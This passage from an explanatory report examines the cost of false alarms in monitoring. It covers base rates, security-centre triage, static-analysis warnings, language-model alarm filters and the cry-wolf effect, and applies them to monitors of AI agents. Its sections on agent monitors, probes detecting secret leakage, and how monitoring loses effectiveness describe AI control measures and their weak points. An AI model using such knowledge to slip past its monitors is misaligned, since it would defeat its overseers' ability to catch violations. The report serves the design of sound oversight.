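The last few extra alarms therefore add the most delay. Ulvila and Gaffney count an intrusion as detected only if somebody stops it before it does damage. By that definition, a looser threshold can lower the detection rate, because true alarms wait behind more false ones. Reviewing the highest-scoring alarms first shortens the wait for obvious violations but lengthens it for borderline cases.

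### How small rates add up over many actions

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions during one task. If a monitor checks each action with a false-positive rate of f, and false alarms occur independently, the chance of at least one in n safe actions is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If errors are independent, a monitor that stops the agent at any alarm and has a false-positive rate of 0.5% per action would interrupt 63% of safe 200-action tasks. To interrupt only 5% of them, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 3,900 per action. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) accounts for this accumulation by defining the risk of a false alarm as the chance of any alarm during a whole safe sequence.

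False alarms tend to cluster. An agent doing something harmless but unusual may set off the monitor repeatedly, while most tasks set off no alarms. Depending on how the alarms are distributed, a false alarm rate of 0.5% per action could in theory mean that anywhere from 0.5% to 100% of 200-action tasks have a false alarm. If false alarms came in runs of ten, they would interrupt about 10% of tasks. Designers therefore need to measure the share of whole tasks that have a false alarm.

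Clustering doesn't always solve the problem. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested an activation probe on AI agents while another agent pressed them to reveal a secret. In new tests on one model, with a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls to the model, the probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. But stopping an episode at any alarm would have halted most harmless episodes.

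A monitor can instead wait for several alarms before acting. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an intruder, and each check flags 70% of intruders and 1% of other users. One alarm raises the chance that a user is an intruder to about 7%, and a second, independent alarm raises it to 83%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* develops rules for how long to wait. In simulations, its simpler rule did better than acting after a fixed number of alarms. Waiting for more alarms works less well when alarms cluster, because a second alarm with the same harmless cause as the first adds little evidence. Waiting also gives a real intruder more time.

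### Attackers can change the numbers

Attackers can change the base rate and error rates, which the formulas treat as fixed. Cárdenas and colleagues point out that attackers can attack more or less often, find methods that the detector misses, or send harmless traffic designed to set off alarms. In the DARPA example, an attacker who caused false alarms on one extra safe session in 1,000 would raise the number of false alarms from 99 to about 760 a day. Precision would fall from 24% to 4%, and a team that can review 100 alarms a day would fall far behind.

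Cárdenas and colleagues recommend choosing the detector and setting that do best in the worst case, within stated limits on how far an attacker can move each number. These limits are hard to estimate. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, instead use game theory to model how attackers respond to a firm's settings. They found that this usually costs firms less than assuming a fixed attack rate, which often makes the detector too strict or too loose. But a firm using their approach must estimate what attackers gain and lose, which is harder than estimating an attack rate. Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, dispute the general claim that game theory should be used instead of decision theory when opponents are strategic. Under either method, a firm that ignores how attackers respond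 could choose the wrong threshold.

### When nobody knows the base rate

Nobody has a reliable base rate for rare kinds of AI misbehaviour. Reviewing random cases can give an upper limit. If 3,000 of them contain no violations, the base rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million reviews, and the result might not hold for a new model.

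Designers can set a maximum false-positive rate and choose the detector that catches the most violations within it. They can also calculate how it would perform at a range of base rates. Cárdenas and colleagues plot precision against detection rate, with separate curves for base rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million.

The best threshold may depend less on the base rate than precision does. In Ulvila and Gaffney's example, the loosest of the five settings is best for every base rate from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 140, even though its precision rises from 2% to 97% over that range. The organisation could therefore choose the right setting without knowing whether most of its alarms would be false. A detector with more settings would need to be adjusted more often as the base rate changed, and a team planning its workload would still want a better estimate of that rate.

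### When a catastrophe has no agreed cost

Ulvila and Gaffney suggest estimating costs from an organisation's own procedures and losses. A false alarm takes staff time and may slow the system for its users. The cost of a miss is harder to estimate. For critical systems, they say, it could include the consequences of an intruder launching a missile or shutting down a power grid. Cárdenas and colleagues add that the costs are rarely known in advance and can change while a detector is in use.

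The threshold depends only on the cost ratio multiplied by the odds of a violation, so the rule does not need a separate figure for each. Making a miss ten times as costly has almost the same effect as making a rare violation ten times as common. But for a catastrophe, estimates of both the cost and the odds could be wrong by factors of thousands. If the cost of a miss has no upper limit, the rule requires flagging everything. Review capacity then sets the threshold, and people who disagreed about costs will instead disagree about how much capacity to pay for.

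A team can also work backwards from a threshold to the costs that would justify it. Suppose the team in the DARPA example has enough reviewers for any of the five settings but chooses the one with 10 false positives per 100,000. That setting is cheapest only if a miss costs 23 to 38 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $50, the team is acting as if an undetected intrusion costs at most about $1,900. People who disagree about the cost of an undetected intrusion may still agree that this figure is too low.

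## What it costs to investigate an alarm

The last example used an invented figure of $50 for what a false alarm costs. In practice, a false alarm mostly takes up the time of the people who have to find out that it is false. Researchers have studied this work at software companies, where developers review warnings about code, and in security operations centres, where analysts review signs of a break-in. Few of these researchers have timed the work, so many published figures are estimates from memory.

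### Where the time goes

A reviewer reads the alarm, gathers context, decides whether the alarm is real and records the decision. Gathering context can be slow because the explanation may lie outside the monitoring system. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a sudden flood of test messages on the network. The networking team sat at the next desks but knew nothing about it. The cause was a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the analysts.

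*From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of security operations, assumes that an analyst investigating an alarm spends 20% of the time on a first assessment, 50% on analysis and 30% on documentation. For a low-severity alarm, which takes ten minutes in total, that means two, five and three minutes. These numbers come from practitioners' experience, because there is no standard way to measure the effort.

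Recording a false alarm can save work later. Coverity's tool looks for bugs in source code. When a user labels a warning as false, the tool reapplies the label if the same warning appears in a later run (Bessey et al., *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, 2010). But old records don't help with new kinds of alarm. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that over half of 596 randomly chosen security alerts had no precedent.

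Besides the time spent on the alarm itself, an investigation takes the reviewer away from other work and delays any real alarms further back in the queue. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), an engineer there could easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, and an important one could go unnoticed among less important ones.

### A thousand alarms a day

Suppose a centre receives 1,000 alarms a day and each takes ten minutes to investigate. The work would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Under the split above, analysts would spend 33 of those hours on first assessments, 83 on analysis and 50 on documentation. Because alarms also arrive at weekends, the centre would need about 29 people working five shifts a week, even if they took no breaks or holidays and had no other duties.

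Few centres are that large. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that the most common size was two to ten people. SANS is a security training organisation, and its surveys have commercial sponsors. A team of ten could review about a third of the alarms if it did nothing else.

Even a small shortfall in review capacity causes long delays. If 1,000 alarms arrive each day and the team can review 950, the backlog grows by 50 a day. After 30 days, 1,500 alarms are waiting, and a new one waits more than a day and a half unless someone moves it up the queue.

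A few bad rules can account for much of the work of investigating alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) studied a centre with about 290,000 detection rules, of which about 9,000 were only for background information. Of the rest, 791 raised alarms during the study, and a minority of those caused much of the unnecessary work.

### Measured and remembered times

Ten minutes per alarm is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. *SherAgent* reports a user study in which analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity alert. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 alarms would take 31 shifts instead of 21.

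*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) timed 108 tickets in a working security centre, from when an analyst loaded a ticket into an AI assistant until the analyst closed it. The study had no equivalent times for work without the assistant, so the analysts estimated them.

| Analyst | Median time with the assistant | Own estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour for a new kind of ticket |

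The apparent savings come from comparing measured times, which include any interruptions, with estimates from memory, which cover only working time. A third analyst, A5, estimated eight minutes for a routine ticket but said that the assistant saved ten minutes per ticket. Both figures can be right only if A5 was thinking of complex tickets when estimating the saving.

*From Hype to ROI* points out that industry figures mostly give elapsed time rather than effort. If an alarm waits three hours for an analyst who then spends five minutes on it, the elapsed time is over three hours. Better records may take a while, since 69% of centres in Crowley's survey still compiled their performance figures mostly or entirely by hand.

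### What security analysts count as a false positive

In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. But in an earlier interview study, Kokulu and colleagues (2019) found that practitioners did not see false positives as a significant problem.

Some of this disagreement may be about what "false alarm" means. Some analysts don't count benign triggers, which are correct but unwanted alarms, as false alarms. One engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that customers also call an alarm a "false positive" when they already know about the activity. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, note that researchers disagree about whether benign triggers count.

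*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of academic research, defines the false-positive rate differently again, as the share of harmless alerts that an analyst labels malicious. An alert that the analyst correctly dismisses doesn't count as a false positive, so two centres with identical alarms could report very different rates. The choice of definition doesn't change the immediate workload, because an analyst usually has to investigate a harmless alert to find out that it is harmless.

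People outside the centre also spend time investigating alarms. Analysts at companies that monitor other organisations' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they passed doubtful alarms to customers to be safe, partly because they feared fines or looking incompetent. The customers then have to investigate, and the centre's records don't include that time.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 analysts six cases based on alarms that their own centre had received weeks earlier. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and to explain why. They were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%.

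Some of the errors would have been serious, because two of the cases were real threats (a computer contacting a server that controlled malware, and a malicious script). The 12 analysts made 24 decisions about these two cases. They got 19 right, wrongly dismissed the threat four times and gave no answer once. If they dismissed one real alarm in six in their daily work, they would miss many violations even if the check were sound. This estimate is very rough, because it comes from two cases at one centre and the analysts had only about five minutes per case.

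Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. In one case, a firewall rule had flagged ordinary traffic from software developers. Eleven analysts recognised the false alarm, but only one explained it properly. A vague explanation makes the record less useful to the next person who sees the same alarm. Several analysts complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the centre's equipment database. Better search tools might therefore save more time than more data would.

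Investigation did not always give a clear answer. The researchers list one case, about routine Windows connection checks, as an obvious false alarm, but in a footnote they call it a true alarm because the computer involved should never have sent that traffic.

### Warnings that developers don't understand

Coverity's tool is deliberately unsound and skips code that would produce too many false alarms. Bessey and colleagues report that customers tend to ignore the tool if more than 30% of its warnings are false, so the company aimed for less than 20% in its established checks. These figures come from experience with about 700 customers, not from an experiment. That experience also suggests that confusing warnings can do as much harm as false ones.

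Customers also labelled true warnings as false when they didn't understand them. One programmer wrongly insisted that C allows a program to write one place past the end of an array. Bessey and colleagues dropped some analyses because the warnings were too hard to explain. For years these included checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time. Coverity reduced the work of reviewing warnings partly by dropping such checks, which meant it missed more bugs.

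Johnson, Song and colleagues heard similar complaints when they interviewed 16 professional developers and four graduate students with industry experience for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). Fourteen of the 20 complained about the tools' output, including false positives and the number of warnings. Nineteen said many tools didn't explain problems well enough. Several also disliked having to leave their code editor to read the warnings. The interviews show which complaints were common in a small group, but not how much time developers lost to each problem. Everyone in the group had used such tools, so the study is weak evidence about developers who had never tried them.

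A clearer message can sometimes keep developers from mistaking a correct warning for a false alarm. A Google check warned developers when they gave a text-formatting function too many values. About once a week, somebody reported that the warning was wrong. It was right every time, because the developers were using placeholders that the function didn't accept. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) says the reports stopped after the team added to the message that the function accepts only one kind of placeholder.

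### Google's "effective" false positives

Google counts a warning as an effective false positive if developers see it and take no positive action. The term therefore covers correct warnings that developers don't act on because they don't understand them, but not incorrect warnings that prompt them to tidy the code.

Google's Tricorder system shows warnings during review of a proposed code change. Google allows up to 10% effective false positives for these warnings, but none for checks that stop the code from compiling. Sadowski and colleagues say that the first author chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily, but that it is consistent with developers' satisfaction and with the limits at other companies.

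In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" on warnings from Google's Tricorder more than 5,000 times a day, and users clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day, roughly 5% as often. If this ratio goes above 10% for one analyser, the Tricorder team disables that analyser until its developers improve it. The clicks probably understate the share of effective false positives, because Google's definition includes warnings that people ignore without clicking anything.

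An earlier Google project had less favorable results. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from the FindBugs tool. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings, but developers fixed only 16% of all the warnings. The effective false positive rate was therefore 84% if only a fix counts as action, and at most 56% if filing a report counts too.

Google's measure is useful for a company that wants developers to fix more bugs. It is less suitable for a safety check, because ignoring a true alarm worsens the check's score. A team that removed every check with a poor score could remove some that were finding real violations.

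### When the warning arrives

Facebook found that the timing of warnings can matter more than the number of false alarms. At first, its Infer tool ran every night on the company's whole Android codebase. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the resulting issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Almost nobody fixed them, although the team thought that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false.

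The team then ran the same analysis on each proposed code change and posted the results during code review. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that developers fixed over 70% of the issues after that. When Facebook released Infer publicly in 2015, it put the recent figure at around 80%.

Developers gave two explanations. They were already thinking about the code during review, but had to put aside another problem to deal with a warning from the nightly run. A warning during review was also more likely to reach the right person, since it concerned a change that the developer had just made. A warning about old code might concern work by someone who had left the company.

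This was not a controlled experiment, because the analysis was the same but the nightly run covered existing code, while the later system normally reported only problems that a change had introduced. The bugs that remain in old code may be less worth fixing, since serious ones are more likely to have been found already. In a Google survey, developers considered 74% of the problems found during compilation to be real, but only 21% of those found in code that was already in use. Sadowski and colleagues attribute this gap to earlier testing and review, which would have caught many of the important errors.

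### AI-written vulnerability reports

Open-source projects have recently faced a similar problem with reports from outsiders. The best-known case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The project used to pay bounties for security vulnerabilities, and language models made it easy to submit convincing reports of ones that did not exist.

In July 2025, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about one in five submissions was AI-generated junk and that only about 5% of that year's submissions described a genuine vulnerability. He estimated that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. Even at the low end, the team would spend 30 person-hours on 20 reports to find one real vulnerability. The project ended its bounty at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for poor reports.

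In spring 2026, Stenberg said that most of the junk reports had since been replaced by a large number of new ones, many of them very good, which took hours of work a day. A maintainer can close a false report after investigating it, but a real vulnerability also needs a fix and a public warning. Better precision makes the work more worthwhile, but it can still leave a small team with too much to do.

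### Why AI transcripts need their own measurements

None of these times transfers directly to alarms about AI systems. A code warning usually points to a particular line, and a security alarm to a computer and a rule. But an alarm about an AI agent may concern one action in a record of hundreds, and whether that action is a violation may depend on an instruction from much earlier.

Review time can therefore vary greatly with how much the reviewer has to read. At 250 words a minute, reading a 50,000-word transcript takes 200 minutes. Reading a thousand such transcripts a day would fill about 417 shifts, compared with 21 in the earlier example. If the reviewer needs only the 500 words around the flagged action, the reading takes two minutes. Software that summarises transcripts or does the first review could also reduce the time, but people would need to check how often it causes reviewers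 to miss a real violation.

Some decisions may also be harder. A security analyst can often settle whether an alarm is real by checking the computer for malware. If the property is "the model does not deliberately deceive users", a reviewer may have to decide whether a false statement was deliberate or a mistake. Having a second person review every case would double the labour, and resolving any disagreements would add to it.

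To find out how long its investigations take, an organisation can time reviewers on a sample of alarms from its monitor, with some known violations mixed in. It should record waiting and interruptions separately from work. Including known violations would also show how often reviewers dismiss alarms about real violations, which matters because faster reviews may miss more of them.

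## Ways to reduce the number of alarms people must read

Reviewers spend less time investigating if fewer alarms reach them, but some ways of removing alarms can hide a real violation. A more precise analysis avoids this risk because it removes only alarms that it has proved false. Grouping related alarms is equally safe if there is a proof that when one alarm in the group is false, the others are too. Ranking shows reviewers the likeliest violations first and delays the rest. Filters delete alarms without proof, so they can lose real ones.

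### Refining the analysis automatically

ASTRÉE's developers traced false alarms to their causes by hand and wrote new abstract domains to remove them. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automates a similar process. It starts with a coarse over-approximation of a program and uses each false alarm to make the approximation more precise. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) presented the general method, and Microsoft's SLAM project independently developed a version for C programs.

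Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011), in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, give an example with a lock that a program must acquire and release in strict alternation. The program acquires the lock if x > 0, does some work that leaves x unchanged, and then releases the lock if x > 0. SLAM checks it in four steps:

1. It builds a simplified program that records whether the lock is held but nothing about x, so each test of x can go either way.
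2. It searches every path through the simplified program. One path skips the first step and then releases a lock that the program never acquired.
3. It checks whether the real program can follow that path. This would require x > 0 to be false at the first test and true at the second, which is impossible.
4. It adds the fact "x > 0" to the simplified program and searches again. Both tests now go the same way, and no path breaks the rule.

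The simplified program includes every path the real one can take, and refinement removes only paths that a proof has ruled out. If the real program can follow the path in step 3, SLAM reports an error. The process may also keep finding impossible paths forever. Users therefore set a time limit, and an unfinished check counts as an alarm.

*SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) compared two versions of the SLAM tool on 69 Windows device drivers, the programs that operate hardware. Each driver was checked against 83 rules, for a total of 5,727 checks. On an older type of driver, the new version reduced false alarms, including unfinished checks, from 25.7% to under 4%. On drivers built with a newer framework, the rate was under 0.05%. These appear to be percentages of all checks rather than of alarms. Both versions used CEGAR, so the comparison measures the benefit of improving CEGAR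 rather than of using it. The newer framework also helped, because its designers tried to change any part whose rules were hard to express.

The guarantee depends on the checker being implemented correctly. While building the new version, Ball and colleagues found that the old one sometimes ruled out too many paths, which could make it pass a driver that contained a violation.

### Grouping alarms that are false together

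Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Sound Non-Statistical Clustering of Static Analysis Alarms*, describe a case in which only one of 273 buffer overflow alarms about commercial software identified a real error. A buffer overflow occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for an array. Many such alarms depend on one another, so a reviewer may not have to check them all.

For example, GNU Chess looks up the square that a piece leaves and the square it moves to. When a pawn moves two squares, the program also looks up the square in between, whose position is the average of the other two. An analyser raised an alarm at each of the three lookups. If the first two positions are between 0 and 63, their average is too, so a reviewer who shows that the first two alarms are false has also shown that the third is false.

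The clustering tool finds these links by assuming that some alarms are false and working out what follows. Suppose an array has seven entries, numbered 0 to 6, and a loop reads entries i − 2, i − 1, i + 1 and i + 2, with an alarm on each read. If reading entries i − 2 and i + 2 is safe, i must be between 2 and 4. The other two entries are then between 1 and 5, so their alarms are also false. The reviewer has to check two alarms instead of four.

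Lee and colleagues found that 45% of alarms in 14 open-source programs depended on other alarms, so that proving the main alarms false would prove the dependent ones false too. Reviewers can skip all the dependent alarms only if the other 55% turn out to be false. If a main alarm is real, the proof no longer covers the alarms that depend on it. Wrongly dismissing a main alarm is also a more serious mistake, because it could dismiss several other real alarms.

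### Reading the likeliest violations first

Kremenek and Engler (2003), in *Z-Ranking*, proposed a statistical way to order alarms. Programmers follow most rules most of the time, so if a check passes in 49 places and fails in one, the failure is probably a mistake in the program. If the check fails in half of the places, the analyser has probably misunderstood the code. For a group of n related checks, of which a share p pass, the score is

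z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is a chosen baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, 49 passes and one failure give a score of 6.8, while five of each give 0. Four passes and one failure give only 1.3, because five checks are little evidence. Reviewers start with the alarms from the highest-scoring groups.

A fixed ranking doesn't use what reviewers learn as they work. Kremenek, Ashcraft and colleagues addressed this in *Correlation Exploitation in Error Ranking* by using correlations between alarms. Raghothaman, Kulkarni and colleagues developed the idea in a tool called Bingo, described in *User-Guided Program Reasoning using Bayesian Inference* (2018). An analyser reaches each alarm through a chain of deductions, and Bingo gives each deduction a probability of being right, such as 95%. When a user labels an alarm, Bingo uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of all the other alarms.

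In one example, an analyser looked for data races in a file server. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. Bingo gave the top alarm a 0.398 probability of being real, but the user found that it was false. The probability of a related alarm, which depended on the same faulty deduction, then fell from 0.324 to 0.030. An unrelated alarm, which was real, stayed at 0.279 and moved to the top of the list.

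To find every real alarm across 16 Java programs and Android apps, users would have to inspect 58.5% fewer alarms with Bingo than in random order, and 44.2% fewer than with a ranking based on an earlier alarm classifier. These figures assume that users stop after the last real alarm, but in practice they can't know which one is the last. Raghothaman and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early gives up any soundness guarantee. For safety-critical software, somebody still has to read the whole list, although ranking may help engineers find and fix real errors sooner.

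### Language models as filters

Language models can read code and judge whether an alarm is real, at far lower cost than a person. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the Chinese technology company Tencent, using 433 alarms from the company's own analyser on its advertising software. Tencent's reviewers had found that 328 were false and 105 were real.

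The best method used program analysis to extract the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the suspected error. A language model then judged whether those conditions could all be true at the same time. The researchers ran each case three times and took the majority answer.

| Model | False alarms removed | Real bugs dismissed | Cost per alarm | Time per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 25% | $0.02 | 13 seconds |
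| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% | $0.12 | 17 seconds |
| Qwen3-Coder | 98% | 21% | $0.0056 | 16 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 14% | $0.0025 | 58 seconds |

At these rates, Claude Opus 4 would process all 433 alarms in about two hours for $52. Tencent staff estimated that people take 10 to 20 minutes per alarm, which would come to 72 to 144 hours. But the model would also dismiss about 13 of the 105 real bugs.

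The program analysis made a large difference. Without it, when the researchers just asked the same models whether each alarm was real, the models removed only 26% to 52% of the false alarms and dismissed 16% to 38% of the real bugs. An older learned classifier was right about 76% of the alarms because it labeled every alarm false. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a filter when most alarms are false.

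Du and colleagues say that companies expect a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs, but the best method fell short of this with all four models. They conclude that people still need to review some alarms, but that a model could replace one of Tencent's two rounds of review. They also report that a model's explanation cut the time a reviewer needs from about ten minutes to three. However, a convincing but wrong explanation could lead the reviewer to dismiss a real bug.

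These results come from one part of one company and cover three common types of bug, mostly in short pieces of code. The cases that every method got wrong were in functions about 96 lines longer, on average, than those in the rest of the data. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports similar findings for general-purpose coding agents, which can filter out most false alarms from security analysers but may also suppress real vulnerabilities.

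### Why a model's dismissal ends the guarantee

Engineers using a sound analyser can prove a program safe only by showing that every alarm is false. A language model that dismisses an alarm only predicts that it is false. Once the model has deleted even one alarm, the program may contain a violation that nobody will see, and the analyser's proof no longer covers the analyser and model together.

If a learned filter dismisses alarms, the check is no longer guaranteed to catch every violation. Good test results can't restore that guarantee, just as they can't make any other learned detector sound. The guarantee is also lost when a person dismisses an alarm on a hunch.

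A model can help without this risk if a sound tool checks its work. For example, it could suggest a bound on a variable that would remove a false alarm, and the analyser could try to prove the bound before using it. A wrong suggestion would waste some time but would not hide a real error.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) similarly divides the work between a language model and a static analyser. The model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the conditions in which the suspicious code runs, and the analyser then decides whether the alarm stands. The evaluation compares this method with letting the model decide, using 40 real bugs and 160 false alarms. A harness that leaves out the dangerous conditions could still hide a real bug, so the method also needs a reliable way to check the harness.

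### Giving up soundness on purpose

Some researchers argue that most tools should not aim for soundness. In a 2015 manifesto in Communications of the ACM, Livshits and colleagues introduced the word "soundy" for analysers that cover every behaviour of most language features but deliberately ignore some behaviour of a few difficult ones. Reflection, for example, lets a Java program choose while it runs which code to use. As with JavaScript's eval, allowing for everything reflection might do would make the results too vague and often make the analyser too slow. Many users, such as programmers looking for bugs, can tolerate some missed violations.

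The manifesto also warns that ignoring reflection may cause an analyser to skip most of the code in a large program such as Eclipse, a widely used programming environment. Livshits and colleagues therefore ask researchers to list what their tools leave out and measure the effect, for example by comparing an analyser's results with what programs do when they run.

O'Hearn (2019), in *Incorrectness logic*, went further and developed a logic for proving that bugs exist. Let post(c, p) be the set of all states that a program c can reach from the starting states p. To prove a program correct in the traditional way, an analyser finds a set q that contains all of them:

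post(c, p) ⊆ q.

Incorrectness logic reverses this and requires every state in q to be reachable:

q ⊆ post(c, p).

Any error in q can happen, but q may leave out other reachable errors. An analyser that reports only errors in q is therefore complete but not sound.

Suppose a program sets y to the square of any whole number. A traditional analyser might record only that y is at least 0. An analyser based on incorrectness logic might record that y can be 0, 1 or 4. The table shows what each would report about three possible divisions.

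| Next calculation | Can it divide by zero? | Analyser that knows y ≥ 0 | Analyser that knows y can be 0, 1 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(y − 3) | No | False alarm | Correct pass |
| 1/(y − 4) | Yes | True alarm | True alarm |
| 1/(y − 25) | Yes | True alarm | Missed violation |

*Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) describes Pulse-X, an analyser the researchers built on this approach. Not every error it can prove is worth reporting. For example, a function that uses a memory address will crash if other code passes it an empty one, but this may never happen. With a few exceptions, Pulse-X reports an error only if it can occur however other code calls the function. The researchers proved that such an error is always real unless the program never uses the function.

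A proof that every alarm is real depends on its assumptions, just as a proof of soundness does. Pulse-X has such a proof but still raised false alarms in practice. It reported 30 problems in a 2021 version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fifteen were real, and OpenSSL's maintainers accepted fixes for all of them. The researchers judged ten others likely to be false and were unsure about five. The false alarms arose because OpenSSL calls functions whose code Pulse-X couldn't see, a case the proof doesn't cover. Suppressing every report that involved unknown code would have removed all the observed false alarms, but also 5 of the 15 real bugs.

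Tools of this kind can still be very useful. *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, a keynote about Facebook's RacerD analyser, reports that RacerD led to more than 2,500 concurrency problems being found and fixed. A proof also shows that RacerD's alarms are real under certain assumptions.

### When users need proof that there are no errors

A count of repaired bugs doesn't show how many remain, which matters most to people who have to show that a system is free of some kind of error. The aviation standard DO-333 sets rules for using mathematical methods to check aircraft software. Chapman, in *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*, quotes its requirement that a formal analysis be sound, meaning that it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". An analyser that deliberately skips difficult features can find errors in flight software, but if it reports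 none, that is not a proof under this definition.

The two sides are mostly describing different uses. A company that runs a bug-finder on a phone app benefits from each bug it fixes, even if the tool misses others. The Airbus engineers who used ASTRÉE needed a proof, so even if they had first removed obvious errors with a bug-finder, they would still have needed the sound analysis.

### A filter applied to 100 alarms

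Suppose a sound analyser raises 100 alarms, of which 5 are real, and a language model then removes 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones. The table gives the average result if a person needs 15 minutes to review each alarm.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms to review | 5 | 4.5 |
| False alarms to review | 95 | 4.75 |
| Precision | 5% | 49% |
| Review time | 25 hours | 2.3 hours |

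The filter saves almost 23 hours, and about half of the remaining alarms are real. But it also deletes 0.5 real violations on average. If its mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that it deletes at least one of the five real violations.

Whether deleting these alarms is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed violation could do. The 91 or so deleted alarms contain half a violation on average, so finding one by reading deleted alarms would take about 45 hours. A team might reasonably risk missing a bug that makes an app close unexpectedly, but not one that could make an aircraft crash.

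The filter looks better if the team never had 25 hours. Without it, reviewers could read only nine alarms in 2.3 hours, and if they chose at random they would find about half a violation on average instead of 4.5. The team could also move alarms to the back of the queue instead of deleting them, which would turn the filter into a ranking. Engineers who needed a proof would still have to investigate all 100 alarms.

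## How people respond to frequent false alarms

The calculation for 100 alarms assumed that a reviewer judges the last alarm as carefully as the first. If people become less careful after many false alarms, they will miss more of the real ones as well as lose time. Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect when people respond to alarms more slowly or less often after experiencing false ones. Researchers have repeatedly produced the effect in laboratory experiments, but it is harder to identify in hospitals and control rooms, where people who hear many false alarms often have other reasons for missing a real one.

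### Four possible causes

Suppose a nurse near the end of a night shift doesn't respond to an alarm for a real emergency. Earlier false alarms may have taught the nurse to distrust the monitor. Emergencies may be so rare on the ward that the nurse no longer expects one. The nurse's attention may have faded after ten hours of monitoring, or the nurse may have been busy with another patient.

Shorter shifts would help with fading attention and more staff would help with workload, but neither would restore trust in a monitor that is usually wrong. The rarity of real violations is the cause of misses that is hardest to separate from distrust. When a check has a precision of 1%, reviewers may miss a real violation because they distrust the check or because they have stopped expecting violations, and removing false alarms would help with both.

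To isolate the effect of false alarms, researchers have to change how many there are and keep everything else the same. A few laboratory experiments do this. Others change only how rare the real events are, or how busy people are. Researchers who study hospitals, air traffic control and AI coding tools have mostly had to study false alarms as they occurred, without controlling how many there were.

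### Experiments on distrust

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in experiments described in the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. An experimenter told volunteers they would soon receive a painful electric shock, then called it off and later announced another one. Volunteers showed weaker signs of fear after the second announcement, such as a smaller rise in heart rate. But people who are less frightened may still act on a warning, for example by leaving the building when a second fire alarm sounds.

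Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how often students responded to alarms while working on a main task. They set the share of true alarms at 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to that share, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

Matching, or responding to alarms at the rate they turn out to be true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are real. If 25% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time, while responding to a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time. If a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to respond to every alarm, but a person who matches will ignore three-quarters of the real ones.

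By the same rule, if only 1% of a check's alarms were real, a person would ignore 99% of the real ones. Bliss and colleagues did not test alarms that unreliable, and a reviewer who can look into each alarm doesn't have to choose at random which ones to act on. Their result is most relevant when people must decide quickly with little information.

### An alarm that was worse than none

A designer who accepts false alarms to avoid misses needs to know which error harms the user more. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge went out of its safe range and the student had to press a key as soon as possible. One group had no help, and each of the other three had a different automatic alarm.

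| Alarm | Failures flagged, out of 40 | False alarms | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.88 seconds |

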